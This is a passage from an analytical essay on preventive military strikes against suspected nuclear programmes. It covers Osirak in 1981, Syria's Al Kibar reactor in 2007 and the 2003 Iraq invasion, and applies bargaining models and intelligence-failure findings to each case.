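The highest figure, 25 kilograms a year, is hard to believe. A reactor built to make plutonium produces roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. Osirak would have had to match that yield while running every day at its full rated power of 70 megawatts, and Reiter notes that in practice it could have run at only 40. The Israeli figure is physically possible, but Iraq could have reached it only if nobody interfered.

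Any Iraqi attempt to make plutonium for a weapon at Osirak would probably have met interference. Under the contract, French staff were to work at the reactor until 1989, and they sent home daily reports. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, probably with cameras running in between. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms. It would also have used up fuel faster than research did, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. France was also developing a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7%, too low for direct use in a bomb. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later wrote that a core designed for Caramel could not have taken fuel meant for plutonium production.

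Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told the US Congress after the raid that inspections would have failed. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. This is a good answer to the fear that Iraq would cheat in secret, but a weaker one to the fear that it would one day stop caring whether it was caught, as it did in 1990.

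### Why Begin's government did not wait

Israel first asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979, saboteurs blew up a warehouse on the French coast where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Many historians link Israel to the murders of three scientists working for Iraq. In September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq war, Iranian jets bombed Osirak but caused only minor damage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Israel's chief of army intelligence had urged Iran to attack the reactor.

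Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued for an Israeli raid before his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes the debate in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy and others questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a raid would work, and expected serious political damage. Begin told them, "There will be no other Holocaust in this century!", and nobody openly opposed him.

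Iraq met the usual tests of restraint by belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting inspectors at Osirak. This did not protect it, because Begin expected an Iraqi bomb whether or not Israel attacked. His estimate of q in the earlier inequality was close to one. Iraq had sent hundreds of tanks to fight Israel in 1973, and Saddam's statements gave Begin reason to doubt his promises. Captured Iraqi records later showed Saddam telling his aides, between 1978 and 1981, that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Begin was right that Saddam wanted these weapons, but he overestimated how much Osirak could help Iraq build them.

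Some estimates in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb, according to FAS, but Begin thought he had only weeks to act. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Israeli intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November. Begin believed that bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the attack. Two days after the raid, he told the public that Israel had chosen to act "now, not later, because later may be too late", as quoted in CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012). The timing depended on what Begin believed, although Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed the danger of fallout.

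The bargaining model can include this kind of deadline. In the earlier example, a state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.65 could still accept a deal, because peace was worth up to 1.55 to it and attacking was worth 1.5. That example assumed that a war would do 0.1 of damage to the state whenever it fought. If a later war would do 0.3 of damage, the state's threat to fight later is weaker, the best peace on offer falls to 1.35, and it attacks now. The rival doesn't have to be close to a bomb, as long as attacking is about to become much more damaging to the state.

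On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes, and all returned safely. Iraq could do little to punish Israel because its army was fighting Iran. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the IAEA suspended its technical assistance to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. The United States delayed some aircraft deliveries for a few months. These penalties were mild for an Israeli government that thought it had prevented a second Holocaust.

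Begin announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. Other governments could see from the raid that an inspected reactor standing in the open was not safe. Talbot (2023) notes in *Israel's Begin Doctrine* that Iran later spread out its plants and protected the most important ones.

### Iraq's programme after the raid

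In September 1981 Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned before the raid, and told him to work on a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed what Iraq intended. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built other plants they did not know about. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, hide sources of heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

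Without the French reactor, Iraq turned mainly to enriched uranium. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, by the former weapons inspector David Albright (1997), reports that Iraqi scientists had looked at enrichment before the raid but that, by Iraq's own account, the leadership decided to pursue it only afterwards. Centrifuges seemed too difficult at first, so the Iraqis chose electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The method sends a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so that it lands in a different collector from the heavier uranium-238. This takes a lot of labour and money, but the Americans had published much of the technology, the equipment has no fast-moving parts, and export controls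 did not cover the main components.

Progress was slow, and Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav firm to build its first production plant, at Al Tarmiya north of Baghdad, until 1987. The plant was meant to make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By August 1990 it was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright doubts it would have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992. Another group, under Mahdi Obeidi, began working on centrifuges in 1987 and had extensive help from German experts from 1988. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and planned to build a thousand, which would have made about 10 kilograms a year.

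Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures come partly from Jafar and partly from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi defector whom several colleagues accused of exaggerating or lying. The later staff figure has some independent support, because the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The $10 billion is harder to check. Albright says only that enrichment, the largest part of the work, cost more than $1 billion. The programme certainly grew a great deal, but over nine years rather than in a single jump after the raid.

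After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. The scientists planned to take the enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring. It included 12 kilograms of French fuel, enriched to 93%, that had survived the Israeli raid. Iraq also had about 14 kilograms enriched to 80%, which it planned to enrich to 93% with some 50 centrifuges. If the leftover uranium was 40% uranium-235, the earlier formula gives about 10.6 kilograms of product for 12 SWU. That would have brought the total to nearly 23 kilograms, close to the 25 assumed earlier for one bomb.

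A thousand Iraqi centrifuges making 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year would each have done roughly 2 separative work units (SWU) a year, so 50 of them could have finished the enrichment in about six weeks. The hard parts were building the other 49 machines, extracting the uranium from the fuel and making it into a weapon. The work was several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991, and Albright thinks Iraq could not have finished an explosive device before the summer or the end of that year. A missile warhead would have taken much longer.

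### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by up to 15 years. American officials, including Dick Cheney, have credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands in the Gulf War. Reiter considers Tamsett's 2004 article the best argument for this view. Tamsett thinks the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which brought engineering problems Iraq could not solve by 1991.

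Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer agrees in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the new route was harder and took longer, but she concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. She found that Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability before 1981 was "both directionless and disorganized". Iraq had scientists and had ordered a reactor, but it had no settled plan to use them to build a bomb. By 1991, despite great waste, it was on the threshold of being able to build one.

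Reiter thinks the strike delayed Iraq less than Braut-Hegghammer does. In his view, inspectors and the French had already ensured that Iraq would make little or no plutonium at Osirak, so losing the reactor hardly set back its weapons program. He also dates Iraqi intentions earlier, repeating Hamza's claim that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Even if the claim is true, Saddam could have given the order without providing the people and money to carry it out.

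Jafar, who was in a position to know, told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst for enrichment and that Iraq could not have carried out the programme without it. But Iraq always denied that it had meant to misuse Osirak, so it suited Iraqi officials to present their bomb programme as a response to Israeli aggression. The timing also allows for other causes, since Iraq was at war with Iran until August 1988 and said it had formally decided to build weapons only in 1988.

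Tamsett also argues that, without the raid, Iraq could have spent its resources on a secret plutonium reactor instead of enrichment. Iraq began designing such a reactor in 1985, under the name Project 182. Reiter answers that Iraq probably did so only because it had lost Osirak, and that it planned to salvage pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck. The design never got beyond theoretical studies.

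Several parts of the dispute depend on what would have happened if Osirak had survived. France might have insisted on Caramel fuel, or given way to keep a rich customer. French staff could have left in 1989, and by August 1990 Iraq would have had years of experience with a large reactor. Saddam ordered the seizure of inspected fuel that month, so he might also have ordered the reactor's operators to make plutonium. But at the French estimate of 4 kilograms a year, they would have needed two years to make enough for a bomb, and they could not have counted on more French fuel.

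Reiter points out that by 1991 Iraq still had weapon design problems to solve, including the explosive lenses that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. Having plutonium would not have solved them, so it is doubtful that Iraq would have had a usable weapon in the Gulf War even if Israel had never attacked.

Barak's 15 years are hard to defend, because Iraq spent most of that time on a larger programme than the one Israel had bombed. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* concludes that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed did much more than the raid to prevent that. But it is also too strong to claim that Israel created Iraq's wish for a bomb. Saddam already wanted one, and his war with Iran gave him another reason, so he might have begun a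 secret programme without the raid, perhaps some years later.

In the earlier model, an attack was worthwhile only if s, its chance of stopping the programme, was above 0.6. Israeli planners could be fairly sure of destroying the Osirak reactor, but their chance of stopping the programme was much lower, because Iraq kept its scientists, money and enriched fuel, and its leader now had more reason to want a bomb.

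### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria hid its reactor from the beginning. It stood in a plain, box-shaped building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images, but its outer walls and roof hid the features that would have identified it as a reactor. In a 2012 article in *The New Yorker*, David Makovsky reported that in March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied photographs of the building's interior from his computer. Israel shared the evidence with the White House in April.

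American intelligence officials said at a briefing in April 2008 that they had high confidence that the building at Al Kibar contained a gas-cooled graphite reactor of the type used at Yongbyon, and that North Korea had helped Syria with it. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon produces about 25 megawatts of heat. By the rough rule used for Osirak, it would make about 7.5 kilograms of plutonium in 300 days of operation, close to one bomb's worth. It also runs on natural uranium, so Syria would not have depended on a supplier of enriched fuel. France had refused to sell Iraq a larger reactor of the same kind.

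The same officials had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. They could think of no other good use for the reactor, which was not set up to generate electricity and was badly suited to research. But they had found no reprocessing plant and no sign of work on a weapon.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies would say the reactor was part of a weapons programme. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, keeping force in reserve. Vice-President Cheney wrote in his memoirs that he recommended an American strike and that none of Bush's other advisers supported him.

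Bush had ordered the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so he did not object to preventive war in principle. By 2007, however, the main intelligence claims behind that invasion had turned out to be wrong, and American troops were still fighting in Iraq, which borders Syria. A leader's general beliefs are not enough to explain such decisions, because the same president can demand much better evidence after a serious mistake.

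Olmert did not think he could wait for diplomacy. Publicity would have warned Syria, which could have negotiated until the reactor was running and a strike had become more dangerous. But Yiftah Shapir, an analyst at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, said the reactor was not on the verge of threatening Israel's existence, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. Still, the Begin doctrine did not require an imminent bomb, so Israel could treat the missing reprocessing plant, which Washington saw as a gap in the evidence, as a reason to act before Syria built one.

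Israeli aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007. The Forward's *45 years ago, Iran waged its own preemptive strike on nuclear facilities* describes the reactor as being in the last stages of construction. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up a new building on the site. It said the old one was a military building unconnected to nuclear work.

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. The agency considered that unlikely, and Syria refused further access. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council the next month, but the council took no action. The IAEA's finding did not show that Syria had a plan for turning plutonium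 into weapons.

### Why Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt

Syria could have retaliated with missiles able to reach Israeli cities, and it had chemical warheads for some of those missiles. But a war with Israel would have harmed Syria far more than losing a reactor, and to justify one, President Bashar al-Assad would have had to explain why a supposedly ordinary building was worth fighting over. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until March 2018, which made it easier for him to do nothing. In 1981, by contrast, Begin announced the raid the next day, but Iraq was too occupied by its war with Iran to respond.

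Syria's reactor gave it no protection because it was secret, and Fuhrmann's theory requires that rivals know about a plant for it to deter them. When Israel found the reactor, the secrecy counted as evidence against Syria, since a government that wanted a research reactor could have declared it and accepted inspectors. Iraq had been open about its reactor, though, and Israel still bombed it. Neither state could yet make enough material for a bomb, so neither could threaten to build one quickly if attacked, and Israel could destroy each reactor in a single raid.

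The outcome of each strike depended much more on the country's specialists than on its buildings. Iraq had trained nuclear scientists and engineers, and the oil money to add more. They could design electromagnetic separators from published papers and build many of the parts in Iraq. They also needed foreign help, but could buy it piece by piece from Yugoslav and German companies. Syria had few such specialists and had relied heavily on North Korea for the reactor. A second attempt would have required North Korea to take the same risk again while American and Israeli intelligence watched both countries. The Arms Control Association's account draws a similar lesson from Al Kibar, that a strike can end a nuclear programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

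Money and scientists are not enough if a government manages them badly. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that dictators who rule through personal power in weak states are less likely to build nuclear weapons, even with a lot of foreign help, because they lack the institutions to run a weapons programme. She thought Assad would probably fail for this reason if he tried to revive Syria's programme. Saddam's Iraq had the same weakness, which helps explain why thousands of people had not produced a bomb's worth of uranium by 1991. But Iraq had enough talent to keep its programme going despite Saddam's leadership, which Syria probably lacked.

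Iraq could also hide nuclear work more easily after the strike than Syria could. The world knew about Osirak, so once inspectors had confirmed its destruction, many governments believed that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended, which helped Iraq hide its new plants. The discovery of Al Kibar, by contrast, showed that Syria had already deceived inspectors once, and they spent years asking about other sites that might be connected to the reactor. From 2011, a civil war took most of the Syrian government's money and attention, and Islamic State fighters overran much of Deir ez-Zor.

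It is harder to say whether Assad wanted to try again. Saddam's wishes are well documented because American forces captured recordings of his meetings and his scientists talked to inspectors and historians. No comparable records from Assad's government have become public, although it fell in December 2024. He may have decided that a bomb was not worth risking another attack, or he may have wanted one but been unable to build it.

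## Iraq 2003: how doubt about a hidden programme led to war

Iraq's secret enrichment programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the surprise shaped what other governments believed about Iraq for the next twelve years. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded the country, giving its weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological) as their main reason. By then Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme and no large stocks of chemical or biological weapons. It had created doubts about all three kinds of weapon in 1991, and its later efforts to dispel those doubts failed.

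### What inspectors found in 1991

In November 1990 American intelligence agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. President George W. Bush later set up the WMD Commission to investigate intelligence failures. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) called the discovery "humbling" and found that the memory of it influenced estimates of Iraq's weapons throughout the 1990s and afterwards.

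Iraq made things worse by lying. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction completely and verifiably, and inspectors could go wherever they wanted. Sanctions would stay until the council agreed to lift them, a decision the United States could veto.

In *Cheaters Dilemma*, an Oxford talk based on Iraqi and UN papers, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes how the Iraqi government decided to respond. Its scientists recommended declaring everything at once, since they saw no way to hide programmes with thousands of employees. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them and had Iraq declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. That summer the inspector David Kay and his team photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away large equipment that could only have been meant for a nuclear weapons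 programme. Iraq denied having such a programme, then admitted it within days. Similar episodes followed, and American officials began to call the pattern "cheat and retreat".

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly hiding things more to keep its options open than out of fear of revealing what it had already done. That judgement was reasonable at the time. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, Saddam had ordered his scientists to resume work on centrifuges straight after the war. But he soon changed his mind, because Resolution 687 carried the threat of another attack. Braut-Hegghammer finds that the CIA never seriously revisited its judgement.

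### Weapons destroyed in secret

In mid-1991 Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that it had not declared. Handing them over would have proved that its first declarations were false, and Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to more. So Iraq burned, blew up or buried the weapons without telling the UN, and destroyed many of the records that could have confirmed this. When Iraq began to admit this in 1992, inspectors could no longer check how many weapons there had been. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

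In an earlier article, *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer describes the dilemma this created for Iraq. Revealing more would prove that it had lied before and make the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continuing to deny would also keep the sanctions in place.

Iraqi leaders argued over this in 1995, when inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and settle the matter. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its false accounts of the chemical ones, so an admission would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made large quantities of biological agents, but claimed that it had never put them into weapons, which was hard to believe.

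Kamel fled to Jordan a few weeks later. Iraqi officials, who did not know how much he would reveal, packed documents from the weapons programmes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm he owned, and steered the inspectors towards it. After 2003, CIA reviewers concluded that Iraq had been trying to come clean while saving face, and that its major efforts at concealment had ended the year Kamel fled. At the time, however, the documents strengthened the belief that Iraq was good at hiding things and admitted only what others had already discovered, because some of the weapons work they revealed was new to the inspectors.

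Iraq's leaders also stopped expecting anything in return for cooperating. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and by the end of that year the inspectors had left. In the terms used earlier, the United States was making a threat without assurance, so Iraq had little reason to comply.

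### How analysts came to presume guilt

The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and after 1998 it could no longer learn from inspectors in Iraq, so its analysts relied mostly on Iraq's past conduct. They assumed that Iraq probably still had hidden chemical and biological weapons and wanted to rebuild its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission considered this a reasonable hypothesis, but found that analysts gradually came to presume it was true. They in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

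The nuclear estimates became more alarming partly because time had passed. In 1997 the agencies thought that Iraq, with some foreign help, would need five to seven years after restarting work to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but they could not rule out that it had done so years earlier. By that reasoning, the estimated time to a bomb could shrink every year without any new evidence.

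In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of them decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said it wanted them for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story. After the war the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, found that rockets were the best explanation.

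In October 2002, the tubes became the main evidence for the nuclear section of a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. Most agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought that Iraq, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The WMD Commission mainly criticised the estimate for not making clear how little evidence supported its conclusions. Daily briefings for the president added to the problem, because repeated reports from one source could look like independent confirmation.

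Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, chaired the commission. According to the Arms Control Association, they told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used those conclusions, so it could not say whether officials had exaggerated them in public.

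The more likely an inspection was to expose a real programme, the more it should reassure analysts when it finds nothing. Suppose analysts begin 80% sure that a hidden programme exists, and three independent inspections find nothing. If each inspection had a 60% chance of exposing a real programme, their confidence should fall to about 20%. If they believe Iraq hides things so well that each inspection had only a 10% chance, their confidence should fall only to about 74%. And if they take a spotless site as a sign that someone has cleaned it, each inspection that finds nothing makes them more confident that the programme exists.

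In a speech at the UN on 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove any mention of "nerve agents". Powell took this as proof that Iraq was concealing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a Pentagon study that concluded he was mistaken, and that Iraqi leaders were trying to make sure inspectors found nothing, not even a word in a document, that could be mistaken for a violation.

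### Whether Saddam wanted to be doubted

After the invasion, many people explained Saddam's behaviour as a bluff aimed at Iran. He thought chemical weapons had saved him from defeat in the Iran-Iraq war. According to the Arms Control Association, Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in its final phase, testified that Saddam also believed his chemical and biological weapons had kept the United States from overthrowing him in 1991, and that he wanted to deter Iran in future.

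The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report, supports part of this explanation. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. The White House's *Global Message* (2004) used the report to argue that Saddam had kept both the intent and the capability. But the same investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and that its ability to do so had steadily decayed.

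Even if Saddam wanted weapons later, he may not have wanted others to believe he already had them. The best evidence for a deliberate bluff comes from a military study of captured records and interviews. According to that study, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. He told an FBI agent in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. However, he was a prisoner facing trial and may have preferred to present a failure as a strategy. The theory was also already familiar. Braut-Hegghammer points out that UN inspectors had suggested it to Washington and London as early as 1992.

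*Sanctions with Inspectors* examines recordings and other records and reports no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing. He and his advisers talked at length about how to end the sanctions, and feared that each new admission would bring more punishment from the United States. A bluff is also hard to reconcile with their conduct in 1995, when the government led inspectors to its own files. A government that wanted to be suspected would not have done that.

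The evidence that Iraq tried to comply is strongest for the last few months before the war. In November 2002 Iraq let inspectors return, after the Security Council found in a new resolution that it had failed to meet its obligations. Duelfer later called their return a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). The government submitted thousands of pages of declarations and ordered officials to let inspectors in even when their Iraqi escorts were absent. Early in 2002 officials had considered printing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers. Braut-Hegghammer read their reasons for deciding against it, which included protecting former suppliers and military details of Iraq's missiles. None of the recorded reasons was that publication would expose an active programme.

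Saddam's orders did not always reach the people who had to carry them out. Ministers spent hours assuring their staff that the order to cooperate with inspectors was genuine, and some employees still hid documents at home, in a few cases hoping to sell them. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and foreign analysts were unlikely to be more certain than they were.

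Saddam may have found some doubt useful when no inspectors were in the country, but there is better evidence that he tried to dispel it in 2002 and 2003 than that he tried to preserve it. He also seems to have misunderstood how Washington saw him. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed that the Americans already knew the truth, their accusations would have looked like a pretext, and further proof would have seemed pointless. The CIA made a similar mistake. Its 2006 review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted analysts for failing to look at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

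### When ambiguity is a rational choice

A ruler who keeps his enemies guessing is not necessarily foolish. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a strong state that may attack a weaker one. The weak state first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who are assumed never to make mistakes. The strong state then chooses whether to attack. If it is a dove it never attacks, if it is a hawk it always does, and if it is an opportunist it attacks only if it thinks the weak state is unarmed.

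If everyone can see whether the weak state has weapons, an opportunist will attack it whenever it is unarmed, so it has good reason to arm. Ambiguity can protect it without the expense of arming. Suppose that, compared with leaving a state alone, an opportunist gains 3 by attacking if the state is unarmed and loses 3 if it is armed. The opportunist will hold back if it thinks the state is more than 50% likely to be armed. It will therefore leave alone a state that seems 60% likely to be armed, even if that state has no weapons.

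In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a weak state's refusal to admit inspectors does not show whether it has weapons. If armed states always revealed their weapons, a refusal would mean that a state had none. But a small minority of weak states would do something especially dangerous with the weapons, such as sharing them with terrorists. A state that revealed its weapons might convince the strong state that it belonged to this minority, and so provoke an attack. Armed states therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out, as unarmed states do.

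Even the strong state may do better by not insisting on inspections. It cannot commit to leaving an unarmed rival alone, so demanding to see everything pushes the rival to arm. But ambiguity makes every type of strong state better off only when weapons are neither very expensive nor very cheap. If they are very expensive, the weak state will not arm anyway, so the strong state gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the weak state will probably arm in either case, so an opportunistic strong state would rather know. Under ambiguity, an opportunistic state will also sometimes attack a rival whose weapons would have deterred it had it known about them.

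This gives Saddam a sensible motive for keeping Iran guessing. But the United States could see the same doubt and had a different fear. Suppose a strong state would still gain 3 by attacking an unarmed rival, but would now gain 5 by attacking an armed one rather than leaving it with its weapons. Doubt cannot deter it, and it becomes keener to attack as weapons seem more likely. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two enemies, one inclined to attack it if it is weak and the other if it is growing strong. Whether ambiguity is a sound policy then depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam probably misjudged the United States on both counts. It became more willing to use force after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its intelligence was worse than he supposed.

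Baliga and Sjöström's model fits the years from 1998 to 2002 better than the months before the war. In the model, a weak state can end the doubt at any time by admitting inspectors. Iraq admitted inspectors in November 2002, but they could not verify what it had destroyed eleven years earlier.

### Why uncertainty produces attacks on states that are not arming

Fearon's account of preventive war takes the weaker side's growth in power as given, but *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats it as a choice. A state has to invest in a weapon before the weapon can change the balance of power, and its rival may not notice the investment. If the rival can see the investment perfectly and would rather fight than face the finished weapon, the state will not invest, because it would be attacked before it had the weapon, and so there is no war. Preventive war becomes possible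 when investment is hard to see.

In a summary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. They say Washington suspected Iraq was acquiring them and expected this to shift the balance of power quickly and substantially.

An illustrative rule, which comes from neither model, shows how such a suspicion can justify an attack. Let q now stand for the chance that the programme exists, s for the chance that an attack would end it, and L for what the attacker would lose if the programme succeeded. K is the cost of attacking, and r·R is the expected cost of retaliation, meaning its probability times the damage. Attack pays when

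q·s·L > K + r·R.

Suppose s is 0.5, K is 10 and the attacker expects no retaliation. If L is 100, attacking is worthwhile when the programme is more than 20% likely to exist. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%. An attacker that fears a catastrophe will therefore act on weak evidence, and a suspected state would have to prove almost conclusively that it has no programme to be safe.

The attacks of September 2001 raised L for American leaders, who now imagined a hostile state giving such weapons to terrorists. That November, Vice-President Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

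The same numbers can illustrate Debs and Monteiro's reasoning about mistakes. If suspected states never armed, nobody would attack them, and arming would be safe. If they always armed, attacks would be certain, and a programme might not be worth starting. The outcome must lie between these extremes. With L at 100, the attacker is indifferent when 20% of suspected states are arming. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 20 to such a state and the programme costs 17. Since an attack ends only half the programmes it hits, the state is indifferent about arming when the chance of an attack is 30%. If the attacker cannot tell the states apart, it attacks 30% of them, and four out of five of those it attacks are not arming.

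If L rises to 1,000, only 2% of suspected states arm, and 49 out of 50 attacks hit a state that is not arming. The threat of attack deters nearly all of them from arming, but they are as likely as before to be attacked, because the attacker still cannot tell which states are arming. Better intelligence would reduce these mistakes, but no realistic amount would eliminate them.

American leaders in 2003 were much more confident that a hidden programme existed than the attacker in this model is. That attacker knows that its target probably has no such programme, but attacks because it could not bear the consequences if there were one. The political scientist David Lake has argued that models of rational bargaining explain the Iraq war poorly, and that the war should lead scholars to study how leaders actually think. The WMD Commission's findings give him some support, since analysts read contrary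 evidence as confirmation and a lack of information was therefore not their only problem.

Lake also objects, in a reply on Duck of Minerva, that Debs and Monteiro treat a commitment problem as an information problem. In his view, Saddam could not bind himself never to build weapons, so even a perfect inspection in 2003 could have shown only that Iraq had none at the time. The Duelfer report's conclusion about Saddam's long-term intentions makes this a serious objection. But monitoring can continue after a first inspection, and Iraq had accepted long-term monitoring in 1993. That monitoring could have given warning of a new programme for as long as the Security Council kept it in place.

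The rule also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, thought Iraq's remaining disarmament questions could largely be settled within months. The October estimate forecast no Iraqi bomb before 2007, so a few more months of inspections would have added little nuclear risk. Waiting would have had other drawbacks, because the United States already had a large army in the Gulf. The invasion began on 20 March.

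### Doubt about whether and doubt about where

Doubt about whether a programme exists lowers q, but an attack is still worthwhile if L is large enough. A government that is sure the programme exists may still not know where its important parts are, which lowers s because bombers have to find a target to destroy it. If s is 0.1, L is 100 and K is 10, the left side of the rule cannot exceed K, so a strike is not worthwhile even if the programme certainly exists.

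A hidden programme may therefore be safe from a limited strike. But an attacker that removes the government does not need to know where everything is, because its troops can search the country afterwards and the new rulers can end the programme. Removing the government costs far more than a limited strike but is far more likely to succeed. The figures below are invented and do not account for retaliation. The third and fourth columns give the lowest q at which each kind of attack is worthwhile, and the last column gives the net benefit of each kind if q is 30% and L is 1,000.

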